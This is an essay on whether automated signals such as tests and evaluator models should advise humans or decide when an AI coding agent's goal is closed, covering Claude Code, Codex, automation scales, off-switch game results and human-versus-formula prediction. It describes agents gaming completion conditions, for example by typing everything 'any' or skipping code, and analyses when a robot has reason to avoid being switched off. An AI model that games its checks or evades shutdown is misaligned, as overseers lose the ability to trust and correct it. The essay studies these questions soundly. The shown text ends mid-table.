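# When an Automated Metric Should Advise and When It Should Decide in Tracking an AI Agent's Goals

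## How an agent's goals are tracked, and what makes a signal advisory or decisive

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it reads files, runs commands, checks the results and continues. People now give agents goals that take hours or days to reach. Software measures the work as it proceeds, using signals such as test results, progress scores and a second model's verdict on whether the job is finished. The software can report these measurements to a person, who decides what to do about the goal, or it can use them to close, pause or abandon the goal automatically. Designers of agent software have to choose between these arrangements, as designers of cockpits, hospital alarms and credit scoring did long before them.

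Suppose a team asks a coding agent to move an application from JavaScript to TypeScript, a stricter relative of JavaScript. The agent rewrites several hundred files overnight and runs the test suite, and every test passes. Someone or something must then decide whether the goal is closed. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes a migration in which the pipeline appeared to pass although several pieces of the code had never compiled, which took days to discover. It names no company, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence, but the mechanism is ordinary, since a test can fail only on code that it runs. A person reviewing the result, a fixed rule tied to the test run, a second model, or the agent itself could have closed that goal.

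### The terms

A *signal*, or *metric*, is any score, test result or verdict about an agent's work that software produces automatically. Examples include the share of tests that pass and a model-generated statement that the work looks finished. Most signals are *proxies*, measurable things that stand in for what somebody wants. For example, the team wants a working TypeScript application, and the passing tests stand in for it.

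A *goal record* stores a description of a goal, its status, and the evidence for that status. A *state change* is a change in status that alters what happens next. For example, when the status changes from active to complete, the agent stops working. A progress bar moving from 60 to 70 per cent is not a state change if the agent would have done the same thing anyway.

An *advisory signal* informs a person, and the goal's status changes only if that person acts. A *decisive signal* changes the status without further human action, even if nobody is present. The distinction doesn't depend on how accurate the signal is or how confidently it is worded.

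The word "further" matters because people have nearly always acted earlier, by writing the goal and picking the tests. With a decisive signal, they must judge in advance how to treat results nobody has seen yet, whereas an advisory signal leaves the final judgement until someone can see the particular result.

### Claude Code: a second model closes the goal

Claude Code is the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Its command /goal takes a completion condition in ordinary language, up to 4,000 characters long, and entering the command starts the first turn. A turn is one stretch of work, at the end of which the agent would normally hand control back to the user. With a goal set, Claude Code instead sends the condition and the conversation so far to an *evaluator model*, a model separate from the one doing the work. By default this is Haiku, a small and cheap model. It returns one of three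 verdicts, each with a short reason:

- *Not yet met.* The agent starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance.
- *Met.* Claude Code clears the goal and writes an "achieved" entry into the transcript.
- *Impossible.* Claude Code clears the goal and writes a "failed" entry, with the reason.

No person has to confirm either of the last two outcomes. VentureBeat's account of the feature included only two outcomes, done and not done. The third outcome lets the evaluator abandon a goal as well as close it.

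The evaluator calls no tools, so it cannot open a file or run a command and judges only what the working agent has already brought into the conversation. In the migration, the agent runs the tests and the evaluator reads the output in the transcript. If the condition was "all tests pass", the right verdict is "met", even though some modules never compiled. If the condition also required every module to compile, the evaluator would look for build output and would have reason to answer "not yet met" if it found none.

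Much therefore depends on the condition. Anthropic advises users to name one measurable end state, state how the agent should prove it, and list whatever must not change along the way, such as other test files. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits came to a similar view while using OpenAI's version of the command to find bugs. They write in *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) that the run "is mostly decided before the model starts". They ask the model to attack its own draft goal by looking for ways a lazy agent could satisfy the wording, and they close those loopholes before the run begins.

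Some signals that change a goal's state in Claude Code have nothing to do with the quality of the work. A failed login, an exhausted credit balance, a conversation too long to compress or a model that is no longer available can clear the goal. An overloaded server leads to up to three automatic retries and then a pause. These signals are also decisive, but few people would object to them. An empty credit balance, for example, is itself the fact that matters rather than a proxy for it, and the agent cannot continue whatever anybody decides.

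The verdict "not yet met" is harder to classify because it is advisory for the user but decisive for the agent. Suppose the evaluator's reason is that two files in the billing module still import an old library. A user watching the transcript can read this and need not act on it, but the verdict makes the agent take another turn, and the reason determines what it works on. A log of state changes would not show this influence, because the goal stays active throughout. If the evaluator has misread the transcript, its reason can lead the agent to fix something that was not broken.

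### Codex: the working model closes its own goal

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also gained a /goal command. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, recorded its arrival on 30 April, and the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported its general release on 21 May. In Codex, the model that does the work also judges it. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, which Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* adds that Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition, and advises users to treat the run as a background task that they need not monitor.

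Codex's code is public, and several programmers have published analyses of it. One, on the Chinese developer site CSDN, reproduces the prompts. 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* agrees with it on who may set which status. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. Codex stores the goal in a database, with its text, its status, an optional token budget and running totals of tokens and time. (Tokens are the fragments of text in which models read and write, and in which providers bill.)
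2. When a turn ends, the surrounding program, or runtime, checks that the goal is still active and that the user has typed nothing in the meantime. It then starts a new turn by itself.
3. Into that turn the runtime inserts a hidden message with the goal, the remaining budget and instructions for a completion audit.
4. If the model concludes that the goal is met, it calls a tool that sets the status to "complete". The runtime saves the new status and starts no more turns.

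The audit instructions directly address the problem of the green pipeline. The model must treat completion as unproven, and the prompt includes the requirement that "the audit must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". The model has to derive concrete requirements from the goal, find the evidence that would prove each one, and inspect the current files and outputs instead of relying on its memory of earlier work. Passing tests count only once the model has confirmed that they cover the requirement, and uncertain evidence counts as failure. In the migration, a model that followed these instructions would notice that the tests never covered the uncompiled modules and would keep working.

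Under this design the test result is advisory to a model, and the model's own verdict changes the state. The audit is a set of instructions in a prompt, so it protects the goal only as far as the model follows them, and it may not follow them fully. Trail of Bits noticed that Codex tends to skip parts of a codebase even when explicitly asked to read all of it, and built a tool, aicov, to record which lines the model had read.

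Anthropic's judge is independent of the worker but sees only the transcript. OpenAI's Codex judges its own work, though it can open every file and run any check. Sean Brownell, a solutions director at the software company Sprinklr, told VentureBeat that the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it is done. That is a reasonable worry about Codex, but it doesn't show which design makes fewer mistakes, because an independent judge that can't inspect the work directly will also miss things, especially anything the worker never mentioned.

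The token budget works differently from the audit. Once the tokens used reach the budget, the runtime itself sets the status to "budget limited" and instructs the model to begin no new substantial work, summarise what it has done and name a next step. The model cannot prevent this, and may not mark the goal complete merely because the budget has run out. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* gives the example of a goal to bring a checkout page's response time below 120 milliseconds. If the agent gets it from 180 to 130 and then runs out of tokens, the goal is budget-limited, not complete. The token counter is fully decisive in setting this status, but the status shows only that the budget has been used up.

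The user holds most of the remaining authority over a Codex goal and can pause, resume, edit or clear it. The model can mark a goal only as "complete" or "blocked", and can use "blocked" only after the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes an earlier version, from April 2026, in which the model could set only "complete".

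That summary also lists every column in the database table, and none holds evidence, so anyone who wants to know why a Codex goal counts as complete has to go back through the conversation. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, requires more evidence in its own coding agent. According to LangChain's *update_goal*, a worker that reports "complete" must attach a note with evidence that it has satisfied the criteria. A separate grading turn, not the report, closes the goal, and the note is there to support the grading result. A worker's report of "complete" is therefore decisive in Codex but advisory in LangChain's agent, where it informs another automatic step rather than a person.

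Whether a signal is advisory or decisive also depends on what closing a goal means. *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, an OpenAI white paper, gives the example of porting a software library called Rich to the programming language Rust, with the original unit tests as the success check. When the same tests pass and Codex has documented the differences, the work is "ready for review". The test result is decisive for ending the run, but only advises the reviewer on whether anyone should use the port. Anyone who calls a signal advisory or decisive should therefore specify the state change they mean. With the same software, a team can treat "complete" as "ready for review" and keep the second decision for itself, or ship whatever is complete and leave both decisions to the automated check.

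### Four stages and ten levels

Engineers who study how people work with machines had terms for such arrangements long before language models. The most widely used come from Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens's *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which divides a task into four stages based loosely on how a person processes information.

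The first stage is acquiring information: in the migration, running the tests and the compiler and collecting their output. The second is analysing it, which means working out what the output implies about the state of the code. At the third stage somebody or something selects an action, such as closing the goal or carrying on. The fourth is carrying the action out, here by writing the new status and stopping the loop. A machine can do much of one stage and little of another. A dashboard that gathers every test result, predicts which modules will break and leaves the rest to the team automates the first two stages heavily and the last two hardly at all. (Whether people perform better with one stage automated than another is a question for experiments.)

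The three researchers described how much authority the machine has using a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the scale as the 2000 paper restated it, with closing a goal as the action.

| Level | What the machine does | Closing the migration goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A person inspects the code and closes the goal |
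| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The tool lists close, continue, pause and abandon |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The tool lists close and continue |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The tool recommends closing |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The tool closes the goal after a click |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The tool closes the goal in ten minutes unless someone objects |
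| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The tool closes the goal and posts a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The tool closes the goal and shows this to anyone who asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to | The tool closes the goal and decides whether to mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The tool closes goals as it sees fit and takes no instructions |

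A signal is advisory up to level 5, where the goal stays open until somebody approves closing it, and decisive from level 6, where the goal closes unless somebody objects.

Claude Code and Codex both operate at level 7 when they close a goal. Claude Code clears the goal on the evaluator's verdict, then adds an entry to the transcript. Codex saves the status the model has set and updates its display to match. Neither product pauses between the verdict and the state change to let a person object. The commands for clearing or pausing a goal don't serve as a veto, because they only interrupt work in progress, and a wrong "met" appears after the work has ended. The user can set the goal again, which is usually an easy remedy in a coding session, provided that somebody notices the error.

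That the two products share a level is also a warning about the scale. It counts how much the machine does without the person, and ignores how the machine's side divides the work internally. The four stages bring that out better. In Claude Code the working agent gathers the information, the evaluator analyses it and selects the verdict, and the program carries it out. In Codex one model covers the first three stages and the runtime carries out the last. Anthropic has put a boundary between the first stage and the second, which is why its evaluator depends so heavily on what the worker chose to run. (The scale has drawn other criticism as well.)

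A single level also does not describe a whole product. Claude Code in manual mode is at level 5 for permission to run commands, because it asks before any action that the user's settings do not already allow, even with a goal active. A user can therefore approve every command and still have no part in deciding when the work is over.

### Between advising and deciding

Several common designs sit close to the line, and small details decide which side they fall on.

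A signal with a default answer can be advisory or decisive, depending on what happens when nobody replies. Suppose the tool asks whether to close the migration goal, with "yes" already selected. If the tool waits until somebody presses a key, the signal is advisory, though the design favours "yes". If the tool assumes "yes" after an hour without a reply, the signal is decisive, even though the screen may look the same in both cases.

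The second version amounts to a veto window, level 6 on the scale. How much authority it leaves to people depends on how long the window is and who is likely to see the notice. Ten minutes may be enough during a working day, when the engineer who wrote the goal is there to see it. At three in the morning, when nobody is likely to see the notice in time, a ten-minute window is in practice the same as level 7.

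Other systems let people refuse a recommendation but ask for a written reason when they do. This is advisory by the definition above, since nothing happens until the person acts. But it puts pressure on people to agree, because agreeing takes one click while refusing means writing a paragraph that a manager may read. A designer who wanted the reasons without the pressure could ask for them whether people agree or refuse, or on a random sample of decisions.

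Claude Code contains a less familiar case, between advisory and decisive. If the agent goes several turns without using a tool and only keeps answering the evaluator, the program stops the loop, prints a warning and returns control to the user with the goal still set. The signal halts the work without human involvement, but the user alone decides what happens to the goal. This seems a sensible amount of authority for a signal that is good at detecting trouble but poor at diagnosing it.

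An automated filter can be advisory when it accepts something and decisive when it rejects it. In the pipeline that Trail of Bits used to find bugs in the Rust compiler, two automated judges, using different models, review each candidate bug. Only a candidate that both accept becomes a "validated finding", which a person then checks before anything goes to the Rust developers. The judges' acceptance is therefore advice to that person, but a rejection by either judge is final, so a real bug that one judge wrongly rejects never reaches the human check. The firm does not treat every negative result as final. When a Codex run ends with "no bugs found", its engineers treat that as an intermediate result, and the goal they write for Codex includes an instruction to keep looking.

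Reading the design closely is enough to sort all of these cases except one. The exception is a signal that is *binding in practice*, meaning that it is formally advisory but people follow it in almost every case. Identifying such a signal requires counting *overrides*, the times a person decided against the signal's recommendation. If a team accepts 99 of 100 recommendations to close a goal, the signal may have been right 99 times, or the team may have stopped reviewing the recommendations. To tell which, somebody has to go back to the closed goals and check whether the work was done.

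## The case for leaving the decision to people

The most cautious way to track an agent's goals is to keep every signal advisory, so that no goal closes until a person acts. People with similar views usually state them about AI in general. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, states that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It also calls for people to have the authority and capacity to override those systems. The quoted sentence permits delegation, so anyone who wants a person to close every goal needs further reasons. Some come from economics and game theory, and another comes from an older moral argument about responsibility.

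### What a written goal leaves out

Suppose the team with the TypeScript migration has learned from its uncompiled modules and writes a stricter condition requiring every module to compile and every test to pass. TypeScript's "any" type tells the compiler to stop checking a value. An agent could label nearly everything "any", compile every file, pass every test, and leave the team with almost none of the protection it wanted from TypeScript. An evaluator model would correctly return "met". The team can forbid "any", but the agent can then add comments that tell the compiler to ignore particular lines. The team can forbid those too, but it will probably think to do so only after someone has looked at a result and disliked it.

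A written goal describes only part of what its owner wants, so software that compares the work with the text can establish only that the work fits the text. A more capable evaluator might guess the rest well, but only the owner can confirm the guess. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *Human Alignment by Intent* commits its adherents to evaluating whether a system pursues "what was intended rather than what was measured". The institute proposes making the intent explicit and testable. That narrows the gap between the written goal and what the owner wants, and most teams should do more of it, but adding tests can't show that none are missing.

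Firms have the same difficulty with employees. A firm can pay a worker for what it can count or for what a manager thinks of the work. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) analyses how best to combine the two. In its model, a worker chooses how much effort to make. The firm can't observe this effort, but more of it makes a valuable result more likely. Both sides can see whether the result was valuable, but neither could prove it in court, so no enforceable contract can depend on it. The firm also has an objective measure that would stand up in court. Effort raises this measure too, but by an amount that varies from one occasion to the next and that only the worker knows beforehand.

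A firm that pays only on the measure gets too much effort when the measure is easy to move and too little when it is hard, so it does best to pay a smaller bonus. Suppose a valuable result is worth 1 to the firm, the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, and the measure responds to effort, on average, as strongly as real value does. The best bonus is then 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance in the measure's response, so it would be 1 for a perfect measure. If v is 1, the best bonus is one half, and the arrangement produces half the value that a perfect measure would allow. If the manager adds a discretionary bonus of one half for results that really were valuable, it is still worth paying a bonus on the measure, but the best one drops to one quarter. The arrangement then produces 87.5 per cent of the value a perfect measure would allow, so adding the manager's judgement recovers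 three quarters of the loss.

These figures depend on the generous assumption that the manager sees the true value of the work, accurately and at no cost. In the model, discretion is limited by the firm's honesty. The firm could save money by calling good work bad, and it keeps its promise only because a cheated worker would never trust it again. The future of the relationship must therefore be worth more to the firm than the bonus it would save by cheating. When the objective measure is good enough, the firm could manage on that measure alone after breaking its word, so workers have no reason to believe it will pay a discretionary bonus. In other circumstances the measure and the discretionary bonus support each other, and Baker and colleagues found cases in which only a combination of the two is profitable. *Performance Measure Congruity*, which extends the model to workers with several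 tasks, likewise concludes that promises of subjective rewards are not always credible.

Honesty is mostly not a problem when the worker is a coding agent. Nobody owes the agent a bonus, and a team seldom gains by pretending that finished work is unfinished, though it might if a vendor charged for each completed goal. The distortion may well carry over, since an agent can also put its effort into whatever raises its score. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. The model therefore supports adding human judgement to an imperfect test suite, but it assumes that reviewers can tell good work from bad, which is what a team most needs to find out.

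The argument from incomplete goals is also much stronger against letting software declare a goal met than against letting it declare a goal not yet met. If the owner really requires every module to compile, one module that fails to compile shows that the goal is unmet, whatever else the written goal leaves out. Someone persuaded by this argument could let software keep a goal open automatically but require a person to close it.

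### What a veto is worth

Even a machine whose only purpose is to get the right result for its owner benefits from a person who can refuse its proposals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a simple game between a robot and a human. Like the economists, the paper starts from the problem that nobody can specify an objective for every situation, and it compares such an objective to an incomplete contract.

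The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It has only probabilities for the possible values of U. It can do one of three things:

- act at once and bypass the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off.

The human can't write down everything she wants, but in the basic version of the game she can always tell whether a particular action would be good for her.

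If the robot doesn't wait, it can either act, accepting the possible losses along with the gains, or do nothing. The best it can expect is the average of U or zero, whichever is larger. If it waits, the human stops the action whenever U is negative and allows it otherwise, so losses become zero and gains are kept. The expected result is then the average of max(U, 0), which is never lower than either alternative and is strictly higher whenever the robot considers both a gain and a loss possible. Waiting gives the robot free information about whether U is positive, which can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

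The result depends on the human responding to U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would sometimes lead to acting and sometimes to stopping, and the robot could do at least as well by choosing the better option itself.

In the migration, suppose the action is to close the goal and release the new code. The release is worth +10 if the code works and −20 if it is broken, and the agent estimates the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. The reviewer in the last row refuses working code with probability e and approves broken code with the same probability.

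| Choice | If the code works (0.8) | If the code is broken (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a reviewer who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask a reviewer who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

A perfect reviewer raises the expected value from 4 to 8 by preventing a loss of 20 that would happen one time in five. A reviewer who is wrong one time in ten raises it to 6.8. If the reviewer's error rate is e, the expected value of asking is 8 − 12e, which is greater than the 4 from releasing at once only when e is below one third. If the reviewer is wrong half the time, the value of asking falls to 2, so the agent would do better to release the code without asking.

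### When the reviewer errs

The condition on e is also the main objection to using the game as an argument for human control, because the machine defers only while its uncertainty is large compared with the person's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

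More capable agents make the condition harder to meet. If the chance of broken code falls from 20 per cent to 5, with the same gains and losses, the reviewer must err less than about 9.5 per cent of the time to be worth asking. If it falls to 1 per cent, she must err less than 2 per cent of the time. These probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that wrongly believes its code is 99 per cent certain to work has the same reason to skip the review as one that is right. At the extreme, a robot that is certain of U will defer only to a human who never errs.

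Designers can't solve this by making the machine more uncertain about everything. In simulations with a population of customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence warranted strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's answer. An agent with other ways to learn about U may have reason to avoid the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A coding agent often has other ways to learn, since it could resolve much of its uncertainty about the migration by compiling every module.

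They then examined a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × (how strongly approval responds to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose answers follow the value of the action, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if its best guess were overruled at random. Both terms are zero for a reviewer who approves everything, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for her. The same is true in the table, where approving all the code yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4, which is what the agent gets by releasing at once. A signal that is binding in practice because reviewers approve without looking is therefore no better than a decisive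 one, and it also takes up the reviewers' time. If that time is worth 1 per review, even a reviewer who does look must err less than a quarter of the time, instead of less than a third, for waiting to be worthwhile.

Later work on the game has mostly made the conditions for deference more exact. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* dropped the bell curve and the particular pattern of mistakes as typically unrealistic, and allowed the robot any beliefs and the human any kind of irrationality. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics. This result shows when a robot will defer to an irrational human, but gives it no general reason to do so. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game (2024)* dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. The robot then sometimes does best to avoid being switched off, even when the human is perfectly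 rational. This is a serious problem for human review of agents, because even a careful engineer who reads a one-page summary of several hundred rewritten files may lack the information to decide well.

Mistakes in how programmers represent human preferences can also remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command, as Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). He argued for systems whose obedience depends on something much smaller than the machine's whole picture of what people want, such as one verified component. This seems the best reply for defenders of human control, because an agent whose confidence may be mistaken should not use that confidence to decide whether anyone gets to check it.

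In goal tracking, a designer can fairly easily keep the program around the agent from recording a goal as "complete" until a person approves, however sure the agent is. The agent then doesn't decide whether to defer. But the designer still has to make the comparison in the table, using the real reviewers' error rates, and may find that the approval step does more harm than good for some goals.

### Someone has to answer for it

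Unlike the two arguments so far, the argument from responsibility holds even if people judge less accurately than the software. If a release goes wrong, its customers can ask the engineer who approved it to explain why, and her employer can hold her to account. They can inspect an evaluator model and replace it, but it has nothing to lose and nobody can hold it to a promise.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, gave this argument its best-known form in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He distinguished deciding, which is calculation and can eventually be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on values and experience that no calculation contains. He thought choosing belonged to human beings, and concluded that people ought not to give computers certain tasks even if computers could do them. When John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research,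 asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum objected to the question itself. He was also troubled by large programs that so many people had altered over the years that nobody understood them. An organisation can go on obeying such a program for years even though nobody there can explain why.

In Weizenbaum's sense, checking whether every module compiles is deciding, while releasing the new version with two known defects because a customer needs it on Monday is choosing. Abandoning a goal often involves both. An evaluator model may be able to work out that no available method will bring a page's response time below 120 milliseconds, but whether to give up, accept 130 or pay for faster servers depends on what the team cares about. When Claude Code clears a goal on a verdict of "impossible", it uses a calculation to settle, at least for the moment, a question that Weizenbaum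 would have left to the team.

A good reply is that the engineer who wrote the completion condition has already chosen. She decided what would count as finished, and she can explain and answer for her rule even though software applies it, much as a manager answers for a spending limit that the accounts department applies. Weizenbaum's distinction seems to allow this for cases the engineer foresaw. The distinction has more force in cases she didn't foresee, such as a migration that compiles because the agent labelled everything "any". Nobody chose that outcome, and she can explain the rule but not why anyone should accept the result.

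Adding a person's approval doesn't automatically solve that problem. Someone who approves three hundred closures a day can take the blame for a bad one but probably can't explain why they approved it. The argument therefore requires reviewers with enough time and evidence to form a view, and with real freedom to refuse. It also leaves open which person should be responsible. Microsoft's *How do we best govern AI* calls accountability the bedrock of the company's principles and says that "the people who design and operate machines remain accountable to everyone else". That makes the people who set up the arrangement at least as responsible as whoever gives the final approval.

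### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has since proposed much more specific rules for its own models. On 14 September 2026 it opened a six-week public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft covering its MAI family of models. Microsoft uses "humanist" to describe advanced AI that stays in the service of people. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* contrasts such AI with "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft's single overriding objective is that people must retain meaningful control over AI.

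That priority is clearest in the code's rule on failure. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that a model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. The model must also never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide what it has done from human auditors. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that models may not expand their own goals, and that any other AI systems they delegate work to must operate under limits at least as strict. These duties are unconditional. An MAI model that followed the draft would accept correction even when it was confident that the person was wrong, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers when it calculates that deferring will lead to a better outcome.

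Two of the provisions that Hennis describes apply directly to goal records. The first requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition, and a model that reaches it may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. So even under a document devoted to human control, an automatic signal can end a run, though people must decide whether to start again. Under the second provision, tool output, the contents of files and web pages, and exchanges with other AI systems carry no authority by default. A model would then weigh a passing test or another model's verdict of "met" as evidence, but neither could by itself authorise the model to do anything.

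The words "by default" allow delegation. The draft ranks the code first, the policies of operators (organisations or individuals that build products on the models) second, and the preferences of users third. Nothing in the provisions Hennis describes would stop an operator from adopting a policy of closing a goal whenever the tests pass. The draft is therefore stricter about stopping and correcting a model than about who may declare its work finished.

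The code is also still a statement of intentions. Microsoft does not yet use it in training, and plans a revised version in late 2026 to guide model development from 2027. The code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and it does not change legal or contractual duties. Operators assume responsibility for the appropriate use of the models they deploy, so a company that lets a test suite close its goals would be responsible for any that the suite closes wrongly.

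## The case for letting a reliable signal decide

In both the economists' model and the off-switch game, human approval helps only if the person judges well. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the experts have usually done no better and often worse. If people who review an agent's work resemble those experts, a team that insists on approving every verdict may be adding mistakes.

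### Experts and formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed this debate in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of making a prediction from the facts of a case. In clinical prediction, a professional thinks about the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a view. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a simple count, makes the prediction and gives the same answer whoever applies it. Some mechanical procedures are also statistical, meaning that they were derived from records of how earlier cases turned out.

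The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were in each person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, whereas the count covered everyone.

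The gap was wider in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, where a 30-item scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81 per cent of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45 per cent. Most of the items were clinical judgements, some very impressionistic, so people supplied much of the information, but adding up the items combined it better than the staff did. Similarly, a team tracking an agent could have an engineer rate how well the tests cover the migration and use a rule to combine her rating with the other evidence.

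Meehl found about 20 such studies by 1954, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the professionals. (He had counted one study in the professionals' favor, but its statistics were inflated and it should have been a tie.) Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl brought the argument to a wider scientific audience in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). One reason they gave for the formulas' success was that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer can change with tiredness, recent experience or the order in which the facts arrive.

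*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest early review, covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. In the main count, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly tied and 8, or 6 per cent, favoured the human. A win required a fairly large difference, about that between hit rates of 50 and 60 per cent, so some of the ties include a modest advantage for one side. In other analyses, the formula clearly won in 33 to 47 per cent of studies.

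The experts had more information than the formula in most of these studies, and never less. Their experience made little difference to how well they did against it. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where people do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. They also argued that a tie should count in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

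### Why formulas do so well

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht thinks the comparison almost guarantees this result. His paper *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) sorts past cases into groups with identical recorded data. Suppose every test passed and every module compiled in one group of migrations, and 95 per cent of them worked. The way to get the most correct verdicts is to answer "met" for the whole group. A reviewer who has only the same data and answers "not met" for some of these migrations should expect to get fewer verdicts right, however skilled she is.

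The argument holds only when the question has few possible answers, a machine can read the data, the future resembles the past, and results are scored by their average. Deciding whether to close a goal often meets the first two requirements, since there are only a few verdicts and the agent's transcript is already text. Scoring by averages is harder to accept. A team with hundreds of small goals may reasonably care about its average, but the success of other migrations doesn't help a customer whose billing fails. Recht makes a similar point about patients and defendants, for whom the effect on the individual matters more than the average.

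The signals in today's coding agents also differ from the formulas in these studies. A test suite is mechanical, but usually nobody has counted how often the goal was met when all tests passed. An evaluator model judges a transcript as a whole and may give a different verdict on a second run, so it is more like Meehl's clinician than his equation. The research therefore supports giving authority to a rule with a known record much more than it supports replacing an engineer's judgment with a model's.

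Anyone who consults both a formula and human judgment must still choose between them when they disagree. Grove and Meehl give the example of a dental school whose equation predicts that an applicant will do well while its admissions committee predicts the opposite. The school must still either admit or reject the applicant. Likewise, a team that treats an evaluator's verdict as advice has to decide what happens when the engineer disagrees with it.

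### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should clearly overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on a Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The researcher should no longer use the 0.84 estimate. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare. Psychologists now use the term "broken leg" for cases in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Each such fact may be rare, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

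Meehl thought people invoked the exception far too often. He and Grove reasoned that when an expert and a formula agree on a yes-or-no prediction, they are equally accurate, so any difference between their overall records must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were right in more than half of those cases, they would have the better record overall. The studies show that they almost never do, so experts who depart from the formula must tend to be wrong. Experts may not notice this because, as the economist Jevons wrote in a line Grove and Meehl quote, people "mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

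The broken leg is convincing because anyone can confirm that the professor is in a hip cast, and everyone knows that people in hip casts don't go to the cinema. A parole board's hunch about a prisoner usually has neither advantage. In the migration, an engineer might know that a colleague switched off the billing tests last week. She can confirm this in a minute, and tests that didn't run can't show that billing works. If she only finds the code odd, or distrusts a run because it finished quickly, she has no comparable reason to overrule the signal.

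The argument has gaps. In the many studies that ended in a tie, experts must have been right in roughly half of their disagreements with the formula, so departing from it did little harm. Grove and Meehl also conceded that many disagreements may involve no special fact. An expert who weighs the same evidence differently from day to day will often disagree with the formula for no good reason. Those errors could hide a smaller number of sound broken-leg decisions, and discouraging the sound ones would make the expert's record even worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this possibility. Even if it were true, they would still want experts to set a high threshold for overruling the formula.

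### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a signal gives a yes-or-no verdict on 1,000 goals and is right about 900 of them. A reviewer reverses 100 of the verdicts. If 40 of those were wrong, she corrects them but makes the other 60 wrong. That leaves 900 + 40 − 60 = 880 correct verdicts, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88 per cent. The table shows how the result depends on which 100 verdicts she reverses.

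| Wrong verdicts among the 100 reversed | Mistakes corrected | Correct verdicts spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
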